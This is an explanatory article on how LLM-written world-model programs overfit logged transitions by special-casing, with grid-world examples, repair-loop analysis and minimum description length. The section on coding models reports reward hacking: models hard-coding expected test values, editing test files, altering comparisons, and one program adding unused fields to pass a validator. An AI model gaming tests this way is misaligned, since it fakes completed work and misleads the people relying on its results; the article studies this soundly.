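# Overfitting in synthesized world-model code: special cases in place of general rules

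## What does it mean for world-model code to special-case what it has seen?

A world model is a function that takes an environment's current state and an action and predicts the next state. A planner, such as a board-game program or a robot choosing a route, tries many sequences of actions on the world model and carries out only the most promising one. In most machine learning work, the world model is a neural network trained on a large number of recorded steps. Since 2024, several research groups have instead had a large language model write the function as an ordinary computer program, usually in Python. The result is called a synthesized world model, and papers also call it a "code world model" or an "executable world model".

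Overfitting means matching the data at hand so closely that predictions about new data suffer. In a synthesized world model, it is visible in the code. The language model must write a program that reproduces a log of observed steps. When a draft gets a step wrong, the language model can find the general rule that the draft lacks, or it can add a branch that returns the right answer for that one step. Both fixes pass a check against the log, but only the general rule helps a planner in a state that the log does not contain.

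### Dynamics written as a program

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, gave the task a form that later papers build on. A state is a set of objects, each with a name, an x and a y coordinate, and whatever further fields its type needs; a door, for instance, has one field for open or closed and another for locked or unlocked. A transition is one observed step: a state s, the action a taken in it, and the state s′ that followed. The log D is the collection of transitions recorded so far. A program f fits the log if

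for every (s, a, s′) in D: f(s, a) = s′.

WorldCoder's full condition also covers the reward and the signal that an episode has ended. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) wrapped the same idea in a Python class whose step() function returns the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. They measure accuracy as the share of the log that the program reproduces, with each of the three outputs counting for a third, and count the program as correct when it reproduces every transition. If the program fails this acceptance test, the language model receives transitions that the program got wrong, rewrites the code and tries again, a procedure known as counterexample-guided repair.

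One advantage of writing a world model as code is speed. Dainese and colleagues found that, once the program exists, running it to predict a step is four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model for each next state. Code can also stay accurate over long predictions. If a predictor gets each step wrong with probability ε, it gets a whole sequence of t steps right only about (1 − ε)^t of the time, so an error rate of 5 per cent leaves about 36 per cent of 20-step sequences entirely right. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed program avoids this decline because, wherever it matches the true dynamics, it matches them at every depth. But a deterministic program that is wrong about a state is wrong about it every time.

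A language model also draws on prior knowledge when it writes a world model. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder needed 50 actions to write a program that also worked on levels with more boxes, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to the presence of Sokoban in the language model's training data. They therefore added teleportation gates, which stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned those too.

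Finally, people can read a program. Tang and colleagues list being able to audit what a system has learned as an advantage of the approach, and Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, describe the aim as representations that are "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans". But code does not suit every environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, recommend it where the transitions are fixed and can be expressed in code, as with game rules or software interfaces. Where outcomes depend on everyday common sense, they think a language model has to make the predictions itself.

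The idea predates language models that can program well. AutumnSynth, from 2021, searched for programs in a purpose-built language called Autumn. WorldCoder and the Code World Models of Dainese and colleagues, proposed independently in 2024, moved the work to Python and general-purpose language models. *PoE-World* (2025) combined many small programs into one model and reached more than 4,000 lines. The name "code world model" has since picked up unrelated meanings. The FAIR CodeGen Team uses CWM for a language model that it trained to predict what code does, using records of running Python code. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a visual world while a video model draws the pictures.

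### Rules, special cases and lookup tables

Much of a synthesized world model consists of branches that make a certain change if a condition holds. Khan and colleagues formalise such a branch, which they call a law, as a pair (c, e). The precondition c takes a state and an action and returns true or false, and the effect e gives the outcome for the parts of the state that the law governs. The difference between a law that generalises and one that memorises lies almost entirely in c.

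A **rule** is a branch whose condition refers to what things are or how they relate to one another. "If the target cell is a wall, stay" is a rule. It applies to any agent next to any wall, including walls not in the log. A **special case** is a branch that the writer added to reproduce particular transitions, and its condition names particular observed values. "If the agent is at (1, 4) and the action is left, stay" is a special case. It has the same effect as the rule and may be true, but it covers only one cell and one action.

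World-model code made up entirely of special cases is a **lookup table**, which stores every logged transition and can only return the stored answers. Dainese and colleagues faced this possibility on APPS, a collection of Python programming problems with tests, which they used alongside their world-model experiments. Their method shows the language model the correct output for an input that its code got wrong, so the model could "simply memorize all possible results" and return them without solving the problem. They therefore drew these examples from only the first half of the tests but scored the code on all of them.

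Some branches fall between a general rule and a special case. The condition "x equals 1 and the action is left" contains an observed number, but in a grid with a wall along its left edge it covers the whole column next to that wall. For any branch, one can count the state-action pairs that satisfy its condition and how many of those are in the log. For a special case the two counts are close, often both one, unless the condition ignores part of the state. Suppose an agent at (4, 4) once failed to move right because a wall stood at (5, 4). A branch that checks only the position and the action will stop the agent there in every layout, including those where (5, 4) is empty.

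People who build these systems write prompts that discourage special-casing. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) presents a method for environments the agent can only partly observe. Its prompt describes the logged experiences as samples from a larger distribution and instructs the model, "Do not overfit to the specific samples." In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) has a coding agent play unfamiliar turn-based games while maintaining a Python model of each one. He repeatedly prompts the agent to refactor that model by replacing what he calls "accidental special cases" with simpler abstractions.

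### A grid world and three programs

A world made of a 10 by 10 grid of cells illustrates the definitions. Each cell has coordinates (x, y) from 0 to 9, with x increasing to the right and y increasing upwards. The 36 border cells are always walls, and a layout may add more walls inside. The state contains the agent's position and the set of all walls. The four actions are up, down, left and right. Under the true dynamics, the agent moves one cell in the chosen direction unless that cell is a wall, in which case it stays where it is.

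The log comes from a walk through the layout with no walls except the border. That layout has 64 open cells and 64 × 4 = 256 possible transitions, 32 of which run into the border. The log holds 40 distinct transitions. The agent moved in 34 of them, and a wall blocked it in the other six. The blocked moves were left at (1, 4) and (1, 7), right at (8, 2) and (8, 5), up at (3, 8), and down at (6, 1).

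All three programs below represent a state as a pair of position and walls. Programs R and S share a helper that computes the target cell.

```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, 1), "down": (0, -1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}

def target(pos, action):
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    return (pos[0] + dx, pos[1] + dy)
```

Program R contains the rule.

```python
def R(state, action):
    pos, walls = state
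    new = target(pos, action)
    if new in walls:
        return state
    return (new, walls)
```

Program S always moves the agent, except in six situations that it names one by one.

```python
def S(state, action):
    pos, walls = state
    if pos == (1, 4) and action == "left":  return state
    if pos == (1, 7) and action == "left":  return state
    if pos == (8, 2) and action == "right": return state
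    if pos == (8, 5) and action == "right": return state
    if pos == (3, 8) and action == "up":    return state
    if pos == (6, 1) and action == "down":  return state
    return (target(pos, action), walls)
```

Program T is a lookup table keyed on the whole state together with the action. If a key is not in the table, the program returns None, Python's way of giving no answer.

```python
W = frozenset((x, y) for x in range(10) for y in range(10)
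              if x in (0, 9) or y in (0, 9))

TABLE = {
    (((1, 4), W), "left"): ((1, 4), W),
    (((1, 4), W), "up"):   ((1, 5), W),
    # ... 38 more entries, one for each logged transition
}

def T(state, action):
    return TABLE.get((state, action))
```

Run on the log, the three programs give the same 40 answers by different means.

| Program | The 34 open moves | The 6 blocked moves | Score |
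|---|---|---|---|
| R | The target cell is not in the wall set, so the agent moves | The target cell is in the wall set, so the agent stays | 40 of 40 |
| S | No branch matches, so the last line moves the agent | One of the six branches matches, so the agent stays | 40 of 40 |
| T | The table holds the next state | The table holds the next state | 40 of 40 |

S's branches don't cause errors on any open move in the log. They apply only at the six named positions with the matching actions. Each combination of state and action occurs once in the log, and those six belong to blocked moves. T's result follows from how it was constructed.

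A score computed on the log depends only on its 40 state-action pairs. R, S and T all match the log on those pairs, so the score cannot rank them. The same layout has 216 other transitions. Even if a program could only move the agent or leave it in place on each one, there would be 2^216 ways to fill them in, about 10^65, and all of them would agree completely with the log. The three programs differ only outside the log, where S lets the agent walk through walls and T gives no prediction.

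In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), agents replay recorded actions through their own code and compare the predictions with what happened. Rodionov writes that passing the replay shows that the code is consistent with the observed transitions but leaves open whether it is correct elsewhere. A mismatch is firm evidence that the program needs revision.

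All six of S's branches are true. The border is a wall in all layouts, so an agent at (1, 4) can never go left. The problem is S's last line, which acts as a general claim that moves succeed. The six branches handle the only moves in the log that contradict this claim, so the last line never makes a wrong prediction on the log.

### Three other ways to be wrong

A program with no special cases can pass its acceptance test and still mispredict. Three such failures are easy to confuse with special-casing, but they need different remedies.

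The program may leave out a rule. If we delete the six branches of S, so that only "move" remains, the program scores 34 of 40 on the log above, and the test catches the omission. If the walk had never touched the border, the log would contain only open moves and the same program would get full marks. The error would then come from missing evidence rather than memorisation, and the remedy would be to collect that evidence. Dainese and colleagues saw a version of this in their benchmark of 18 control and physics environments. The generated programs often mispredicted the states that end an episode, because such states are rare in the recorded data, and a planner then missed the reward that comes with success.

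An acceptance test can miss an omission by chance. In the experiments of *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), repair stops as soon as the program predicts a whole batch correctly, and a batch of 120 has a 4.6 per cent chance of containing no instance of the rule being tested. Over up to seven fresh batches, the chance of stopping on one without the rule rises to about 28 per cent, which is consistent with the 6 runs in 20 that ended with a perfect score and no trace of the rule. In another experiment, the language model saw the expected values for the transitions it was getting wrong, but in 9 of 12 runs it corrected everything except that rule and stalled at an accuracy of about 0.999. It wrote neither the rule nor working branches for the individual transitions. This is a clearer case of omission than the batch failures, which came from the sampling.

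A program can also state a general rule that is wrong. For example, R's condition could be replaced with "the target cell has a coordinate equal to 0 or 9", which stops the agent at the edge of the board without checking the wall set. This version scores 40 of 40, and it would score 256 of 256 if the log covered the plain layout completely, because the walls there are exactly the edge cells. It fails when the agent tries to move into an interior wall, so only a different layout can expose the mistake. Such a program is also harder to spot than S, because its condition looks like a plausible rule of the game.

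Real agents make both kinds of mistake. Rodionov cites an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, of 160 recorded attempts by two frontier language models. In some attempts, the agent noticed an action's local effect but never built a correct global rule from it, which is similar to special-casing. In others, it applied an unsuitable abstraction from a familiar game, which is a wrong general rule. As Rodionov notes, the analysis did not compare ways of representing the hypothesis, so it does not show whether writing the model as code and testing it would have prevented either mistake.

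The last confusion is mistaking a chance outcome for a rule. Suppose the floor of the grid were slippery, so that one open move in ten left the agent where it was. A walk with 34 attempts to enter an open cell would then include three or four slips, and R would get those wrong. To restore a perfect score, the language model could add one branch per slip, for instance "if the agent is at (5, 5) and the action is up, stay". This branch would look just like the branches in S, but S's branch for (1, 4) records something that happens every time, while the branch for (5, 5) records a random slip and will be wrong nine times out of ten. If the log contained the same state and action twice with different outcomes, no deterministic program could fit it. Here each combination occurs only once, so nothing in the log contradicts the branch.

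WorldCoder and the Code World Models of 2024 both assume deterministic environments because, as Dainese and colleagues explain, a random environment has no fixed result to check a prediction against. Later systems handle randomness by changing what the program returns or how it is checked. In the framework of Khan and colleagues, a law's effect is a probability distribution, so a zombie in their survival game can be likely but not certain to approach the player. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) scores a candidate program by how probable it makes the recorded observations, so a single surprising step lowers the score without disqualifying the program. Schwoebel and colleagues keep exact replay and pass a random seed through the program, which works for a simulator's author, who controls the source of the randomness,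 but not for an agent watching a slippery floor.

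## Why does repairing code against a log produce special cases?

In the grid world, the wall rule and the list of six special cases both scored 40 out of 40. Whether a language model writes the rule or the list depends partly on its first draft and partly on how it corrects that draft. The correction procedure, counterexample-guided repair, accepts both, and at some points it makes a special case much easier to write than the rule.

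### One round of repair

Repairing code against a log comes from program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from specifications or examples. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) described a loop in which one component proposes a program and another looks for an input on which it fails. The first component then has to propose a program that handles that input. For a world model, a language model proposes the code and the failing inputs come from the log.

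1. **Write.** The language model receives a description of the environment, some logged transitions and the functions it must provide, and writes a first program.
2. **Replay.** A test harness runs the program on every logged state and action and compares each prediction with the recorded next state.
3. **List the mismatches.** For each wrong prediction, the harness notes the state, the action, the expected result and the program's result. There may be thousands, so the next prompt holds only a selection.
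4. **Patch.** The language model returns a corrected program.
5. **Accept or reject.** The harness replays the log with the new program and keeps it if the score has risen. The loop then returns to step 3, until no mismatches remain or the budget runs out.

Take the log of 40 transitions and suppose that the first draft always moves the agent. It scores 34, and one of its six mismatches looks like this:

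```
state:     position (1, 4), walls {(0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), ...}
action:    left
expected:  position (1, 4)
got:       position (0, 4)
```

To write a special case, the language model copies the position and the action into a condition:

```python
if pos == (1, 4) and action == "left": return state
```

Writing the general rule takes more work than writing the special case. The language model has to compute that the target cell is (0, 4), find that cell in the wall set and conclude that the wall blocked the move. If the harness shortens its error messages and cuts off the wall set, the prompt no longer contains the fact the rule depends on. The model can still write the special case, because that needs only the position, the action and the expected result.

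Step 5 then compares scores. The table shows three patches, first with all six mismatches unresolved and then after special cases have handled five of them. The third patch implements a mistaken guess at the rule, that an agent next to a wall cannot move at all. Assume that ten of the 34 open moves in the log start from a cell next to the border, so this patch gets those ten wrong.

| Patch | Score when six mismatches are open (34 before) | Score when one is open (39 before) |
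|---|---|---|
| Special case for one mismatch | 35, accepted | 40, accepted |
| Wall rule | 40, accepted | 40, accepted |
| Mistaken rule | 30, rejected | 30, rejected |

At first, adding the wall rule raises the score by six points, and adding the special case raises it by one. A loop that compares several candidates will therefore choose the rule if one of them contains it. When only one mismatch is left, both patches raise the score equally, and the special case takes fewer steps to derive.

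The special case also carries no risk, since it leaves the other 39 predictions unchanged. A general rule affects many logged transitions, so one that is nearly right can break more predictions than it repairs. The harness then discards it, even if one more revision would have made it correct. If the log never contains the same state and action with two different outcomes, a language model is certain to reach a perfect score by adding one special case per mismatch. It has no such guarantee if it proposes only general rules. Special cases should therefore be most likely late in the process, when a few awkward transitions remain and the budget is nearly gone.

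A language model is more likely to write a general rule when it sees several related mismatches together. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games that plans with a Python model of each game. When a prediction fails, the agent drops its current plan and briefly collects related counterexamples before the language model revises the code. A one-line branch is enough to account for one blocked move, but if the prompt contains six, the language model must write six branches or find what the moves have in common.

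Researchers in automatic program repair met this problem a decade ago. Their tools tried many small edits to a faulty program and kept any that made it pass its whole test suite. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) repaired students' programs using one test suite and found that many of the accepted patches failed a second, independent one. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the published patches of three such tools and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. Deletion is a different shortcut from special-casing, but both succeed because the tests don't check the behavior that the edit gets wrong.

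### Why the score cannot choose

The score on the grid log could not rank programs R, S and T, and a stricter score based on the log alone would not help. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the first half of the argument, which is that any log without contradictions fits into a lookup table, as the grid log does in program T, so a perfect score is always possible.

The lookup table is even easier to build in the text environments they use. The agent never sees the full state, so a prediction may depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far, and the table's key becomes the whole history plus the next action. Long histories seldom repeat exactly, so two entries have few chances to contradict each other.

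The second half of the argument concerns ranking. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* states it as a proposition about two programs that are identical except that one contains a certain rule and the other omits it. If the rule never comes into play in the log, the two programs give the same output for every logged state and action. Write f and g for the programs and D for the log. Then

if f(s, a) = g(s, a) for every (s, a, s′) in D, then score(f) = score(g)

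for any score that depends on a program only through its outputs on D. The share of transitions reproduced is such a score, and so is the probability that a program assigns to the recorded data. A preference for the program with the rule has to come from somewhere else. The paper names the written specification and prior beliefs about which programs are likely, and it counts a bonus for short programs among the latter.

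The paper applies the proposition to logs that contain no examples of the rule. But the proof requires only that the two programs agree on the log, so it also covers programs R and S, even though the grid log contains blocked moves. With special cases, a program that lacks the rule can match a log no matter how many examples of the rule the log contains.

The exception is a check that covers every reachable transition. For tic-tac-toe, the same paper tested a synthesized program on all 5,478 reachable positions and all 16,167 transitions between them, and found no error that a planner could encounter. A special case would do no harm in such a program, because every transition has been tested. The paper could not repeat this test for its larger games, one of which, a board game called Trike, has more than three million reachable positions.

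An experiment by Courtis and colleagues shows how much the choice of program matters when the evidence stays the same. They gave the language model a fixed sequence of actions from one ARC-AGI-3 game and varied how it had to organise the code. One condition put all the dynamics into a single function, another gave each type of object its own class, and a third left the structure free. In a fourth, the model could define behaviour by object type only where the statistics on past interactions made that easy. They then measured how accurately the resulting programs predicted unseen transitions in modified versions of the game.

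The fourth structure predicted best. The strict division by object type did worst, although it used more tokens on average. Interactions that change several objects at once were hard to assign to one class, and a wrong early guess about the types was hard to undo. The experiment used one game and a low reasoning setting, so the ranking may not carry over to other games. It does show that a language model can write better or worse programs from the same observations, as the proposition would lead us to expect.

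### Selecting what the language model sees

Since the log does not determine the rule, designers of a repair loop must steer the language model towards it by other means. PatchWorld does this mainly through the transitions it puts in the prompt. It covers seven text environments, including a maze, a household simulator, an online shop and the word game Wordle. For each, a language model writes a Python program that keeps a record of what is probably true, updates it after each action and produces the text the agent should see next.

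Bai and colleagues call their selection method contrastive mining. It reduces each action to a type, so that "take mug 1 from shelf 2" becomes taking an object from a receptacle. It sorts outcomes into successful changes, failed or invalid attempts, endings of the episode and purely informational replies. The prompt includes at most five examples of each combination of action type and outcome, and at most 60 in total. The language model is therefore shown actions of one type both succeeding and failing, and has to infer a condition that separates the two.

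Only six of the grid log's 40 transitions are blocked moves, so a random sample of five would include none about 42 per cent of the time. A first draft written from such a sample would probably omit walls. The blocked moves would then appear during repair as a few exceptions to a program that otherwise works, which is when special cases are easiest to add. Sorting the moves by outcome ensures that the first prompt includes a blocked move.

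The repair stage of PatchWorld also tries to show patterns instead of isolated errors. After each replay, it ranks the mismatches by severity, then by how often the same kind of failure occurs, and puts the top 16 in the prompt. The prompt also includes a short plain-language summary of the errors, for example that predictions leave out the visible walls whenever a move fails. Such a summary supplies much of the condition that a general rule needs. The language model then writes several candidate programs, and PatchWorld keeps at most one, whichever most improves the score on the entire replay set. It rejects a patch that fixes the 16 displayed errors but breaks other predictions.

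To see which parts of the system matter, Bai and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. They measured token F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the words of the predicted and real text overlap. The full system, in a variant that also stores some exact text from the training episodes, averaged 0.726 over the seven environments. Replacing contrastive mining with random selection lowered this average by 0.198, removing repair lowered it by 0.092, and removing the check on the entire replay set lowered it by 0.006.

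The relative sizes of these effects fit the argument above, since the choice of examples affected the result about twice as much as all the repair that followed. However, the scores come from the validation episodes, which the repair stage also uses for feedback, so they probably overstate the benefit of repair. On separate test episodes, the full system scored 0.69. Runs that failed outright counted as zero, so a few crashed programs could account for part of the large drop without contrastive mining. The effect of the final check is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs on the test episodes, which was about 0.02. Token F1 measures how well the text matches and does not count special cases, so the experiment supports the claim about memorisation only indirectly.

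Error counts during repair give another reason for caution about replay scores. Repair reduced validation errors from 3,472 to 24 for the science simulator SciWorld, but only from 475 to 446 for Wordle. Yet the programs without stored text scored almost the same on test episodes, 0.57 for SciWorld and 0.58 for Wordle. The test scores measure word overlap, not error counts, so these results don't prove that the SciWorld program overfitted. They do show that few remaining validation errors can go together with mediocre predictions on new episodes.

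The programs contain both good and bad repairs. In the maze, the first draft ended the episode whenever the word "Success" appeared in the text, and the opening instructions contained that word in an example. The accepted patch made two general corrections. It made the test for success stricter and kept the visible walls in the prediction after a blocked move, which reduced validation errors from 127 to 109.

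PatchWorld's validator requires each program to keep fields for hidden information. The program for the household simulator creates five such fields, all empty, under the comment "Adding latent belief fields to satisfy validator", and its action rules never use them. The language model did not special-case any transition here, but it passed the check with a minimal edit.

### Do more counterexamples teach the rule?

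If a special case is the easiest repair when the log holds few examples of a rule, adding more examples might help. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* tested this with a variant of chess on a five-by-five board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general or, if neither general has been captured after 100 moves, by having more pieces. The piece-count rule decides about 2.5 per cent of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players.

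The prompt described the whole game except this rule, which two language models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, had to infer from transitions. To test each finished program, a search algorithm used it to play against a copy of the algorithm that had the true rules. An agent with a correct program should win about half of the points. The table gives the main conditions, which used GPT-5.4 mini unless both models are listed.

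| What the language model received | Transitions showing the rule | Accuracy on the acceptance test | Rule in the code? | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games only | 0 | 1.000 | No | 0.28 |
| Competent games added | about 2 | 0.9996 | No | 0.28 |
| Several rounds of games played with the flawed program, labelled with the true outcomes | 3 to 11 | 0.994 to 0.997 in two rounds, 0 in a third | No | 0.28 to 0.42 |
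| Artificial positions | 120, of which 115 show the rule deciding the game | 0.916 (mini), 0.004 (GPT-5.4) | No | 0.35 (mini), 0.05 (GPT-5.4) |
| Positions from real games | 54 | 0.959 (both) | No | 0.35 (mini), 0.42 (GPT-5.4) |
| The rule stated in the prompt, with artificial positions | 120 | 1.000 | Yes | 0.53 |

The first draft was correct when the prompt included the rule. Without the rule in the prompt, neither model wrote it in 12 rounds of repair, even with 54 real transitions that showed it. GPT-5.4 also broke correct parts of its program while trying to fit the artificial positions, most of which could never arise in play.

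Neither model wrote special cases for the rule either. A program with one branch for each of the 54 transitions would have reached an accuracy of 1.000, but both models stopped at 0.959. These omissions are evidence that models can fail to learn a rule from examples, and show that a loop does not always produce special cases even when they would succeed.

Each condition had only one synthesis run, so chance could have affected any single row. The programs also played only 30 or 40 games each, and the confidence interval around the score of 0.28 runs from 0.16 to 0.43. A larger experiment addressed the first concern by running 20 seeds for each combination of model and number of starting games (40, 120 or 200), with fresh games in every round of repair. All 120 resulting programs lacked the rule. With 200 starting games, none of GPT-5.4's 20 runs passed the acceptance test, so the games did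 include situations where the rule applied, and the programs kept getting them wrong.

An audit then found that the harness cut each error message off at 200 characters and never printed the expected values. The opening prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, so a rule that takes effect after 100 moves could never appear there. The language model therefore had almost no chance of seeing the rule, although it was in the data. The 12 runs described earlier were a rerun with corrected messages, and none of those programs contained the rule. Nine stalled near 0.999, and the other three ended with accuracies between 0.11 and 0.59 because repair had damaged the program as a whole. The rerun covered only the main condition of the larger experiment, so the result with 54 transitions still comes from the original harness.

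The paper concludes that the models translate rules into code but do not infer them from examples. Another possible explanation is that the models trusted the written rules over a few odd outcomes, as many programmers would. The prompt contained a full set of written rules, and without the extra rule, a game that reaches the move limit ends in a draw, so the examples contradicted the instructions.

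Tests without any written rules are some evidence against this reading. In those runs, GPT-5.4 mini passed the acceptance test in two of five attempts at a larger version of tic-tac-toe, which it probably knew from training. It failed all five attempts at the basic chess variant and all five at Trike. Again, no program passed by memorising the log. These results cover only one family of models, in a version from March 2026, and later models may be better at inferring rules.

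Where an agent can still act in its environment, it can also choose which examples to collect. The agent of Courtis and colleagues records what happened each time it applied an action to a type of object in a particular context. If the outcomes vary, it looks for a feature of the situation that separates them and then scores each resulting group with

1 − c / (1 + n),

where n is the number of observations in the group and c is how often the most common outcome occurred. A group with a single observation scores 0.5, and one with ten identical observations scores 0.09. The agent gives priority to experiments on groups with high scores. A branch that rests on one transition thus stays on the list until the agent has tried the same thing elsewhere.

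Without this layer of statistics, the agent completed 12 of the 25 public games instead of 20, and its score for using as few actions as a human fell from 78.4 to 58.2 per cent. The comparison covers everything the statistics contribute to exploration, so we cannot tell from it how many special cases they prevented. In the games where the difference was largest, the agent without the statistics kept repeating familiar actions and never tried the interaction it needed to understand.

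### Coding models and visible tests

Language models have special-cased their tests in ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, reports that the model sometimes did this as a coding agent, most often by returning the values the tests expected instead of writing a general solution. Anthropic attributed this behavior to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. A program that returns the expected values earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that hard-coding was about two thirds lower on average than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

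This behaviour is difficult to measure when programs that take shortcuts pass the same tests as programs that don't. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, so each pass reveals a shortcut. Leading models of the time passed often, and more capable models tended to pass more often. Besides special-casing, some models edited the test files, and others changed how the program compared values. Hiding the tests from the model nearly eliminated the passes.

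These results seem to conflict with those from the chess variant, possibly because special cases are easier to write for unit tests. A unit test usually has a short input that a single line of code can recognise. A special case for the missing chess rule would have to recognise the arrangement of pieces on an entire board, and the program would need one for each of the 54 positions. If this explanation is right, special cases are more likely in a world model when the state is small or when a few fields, such as a position and an action, are enough to identify a transition. No experiment described here has tested this by varying the size of the state.

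## Why should a shorter program predict better?

The grid log gives no reason to prefer program R to program S, but their lengths might give one. Since the 1960s, researchers have argued that the shorter of two descriptions of the same data usually predicts new data better.

### The program and its corrections

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed code. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing hypotheses by description length, which is known as the minimum description length principle. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A one-line program can print a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 throughout. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses will almost certainly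 have to contain the whole sequence.

The simplest version of the principle is a two-part code. Among the candidate hypotheses H for some data D, choose the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number that describe the data with the hypothesis's help.

For a world model, suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 40 states and actions in the grid log, and the sender must transmit the 40 next states. The sender transmits a program, followed by a correction for each transition the program gets wrong. R reproduces the whole log, so it needs no corrections. A program that always moves the agent is shorter than R, but it needs six corrections. One of them is that an agent at (1, 4) stays there when it tries to go left.

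S is this shorter program with the six corrections written into it as branches. Each special case is therefore a piece of the data that the writer has moved into the program. This compresses nothing, because the sender still has to spell out the position, action and outcome of each blocked move. But the score on the log rises from 34 to 40, because it depends only on how many corrections are still needed and ignores the length of the program.

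### Bits for R, S and T

To count bits, we need a code. Suppose that the programs use a small language for grid worlds with 28 building blocks, such as "if", "in", "position", "walls" and "stay", and that each block has a 5-bit codeword. Another codeword, 3 bits long, marks a special case in which the agent stays. No codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one ends. This limits how many short codewords a code can have, because the sum of 2^−length over all codewords cannot exceed 1 (the Kraft inequality). Here the sum is 28/32 + 1/8 = 1.

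The costs are then as follows:

- The "move" line uses four blocks (return, target, position, action) and costs 20 bits.
- The wall rule uses five blocks (if, new cell, in, walls, stay) and costs 25 bits.
- A special case names one of 100 cells and one of 4 actions after its 3-bit codeword, so it costs log2(100) + log2(4) + 3 = 11.6 bits. Fractions of a bit make sense because a code can pack several choices together.
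- An entry in the lookup table T gives a position, an action and the next position, which costs 6.6 + 2 + 6.6 = 15.3 bits. The wall set is the same throughout the log, so we leave it out.

T also needs code to retrieve the entries, for which we allow 20 bits, the same as for the "move" line. The table below adds the program that always moves, with its six corrections written in the same format as special cases.

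| Program | Bits for the program | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20 + 25 = 45 | 0 | 45 |
| S | 20 + 6 × 11.6 = 90 | 0 | 90 |
| T | 20 + 40 × 15.3 = 632 | 0 | 632 |
| Always move | 20 | 6 × 11.6 = 70 | 90 |

S and the program that always moves have the same total, but a better format for the corrections would make S's total larger. The receiver already has the states and actions, so a correction can identify a transition by its place in the log, which takes log2(40) = 5.3 bits. With 3 bits for the outcome, each correction takes 8.3 bits, and the total for "always move" falls to 70. Listing corrections for the six errors then takes fewer bits than writing special cases for them. A special case starts to reduce the total when the same state and action occur at least twice in the log, because one branch then replaces two corrections.

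Whether special cases or the wall rule give the shorter program depends on how many blocked moves the log contains. One special case takes 11.6 bits and two take 23.3, both less than the 25 bits for the rule. Three take 34.9, so the rule is shorter from the third blocked move onwards. Special cases also take more bits when the state is larger. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, naming a position takes 19.9 bits, so a single special case is about as long as the wall rule.

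These savings appear only if one compares whole programs. Suppose a program already contains five of S's special cases and gets one transition wrong. Adding the sixth special case takes 11.6 bits, and adding the wall rule takes 25. A repair loop that always takes the shortest patch will therefore choose the special case, as it would have done at each earlier step. To benefit from the rule, the loop has to add it and delete the special cases it makes redundant, which shortens the program from 78 bits to 45.

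### Length as a prior

The two-part code is equivalent to Bayesian reasoning with a particular prior, a probability assigned to each program before seeing the data. The most efficient code uses log2(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p. Conversely, a program of L bits has prior probability 2^−L, so each added bit halves it.

Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, set out the equivalence for grammars, and the same steps apply to programs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program f given the data is proportional to P(D | f) × P(f). Taking the negative logarithm gives

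−log2 [P(D | f) P(f)] = log2 1/P(D | f) + log2 1/P(f) = L(D | f) + L(f).

The most probable program is thus the one with the shortest two-part description. R and S both reproduce the log with certainty, so P(D | f) is 1 for each and they differ only in prior probability. R's prior is higher by a factor of 2^(89.9 − 45), or about 3 × 10^13. If the log had two blocked moves, the special cases would be about 3 times as probable as the rule. With three, the rule would be about 1,000 times as probable as the special cases.

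These odds depend on the code we chose. Chen advises against treating such probabilities as accurate and uses them only to rank programs.

Chen wanted to infer a probabilistic grammar from a set of sentences. The grammar that makes those sentences most probable is a kind of lookup table, with one rule for each sentence, weighted by how often it occurs, and it generates no other sentences. Chen therefore needed a prior that would count against this grammar. A uniform prior doesn't help, because there are infinitely many grammars and almost all of them are larger than any given size. The prior 2^−L, where L is the grammar's length, gives the list of sentences a low score because it is so long.

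The equivalence also shows how to treat chance events. On the slippery floor, where one open move in ten fails, suppose three of the 34 attempts in the log slipped. A program that includes this chance needs log2(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for each success and log2(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits for each slip, about 15 bits in all. Three special cases would take 35 bits. The probabilistic program gives a shorter total if it can express the chance of slipping in fewer than 20 bits, and the difference grows with each further slip.

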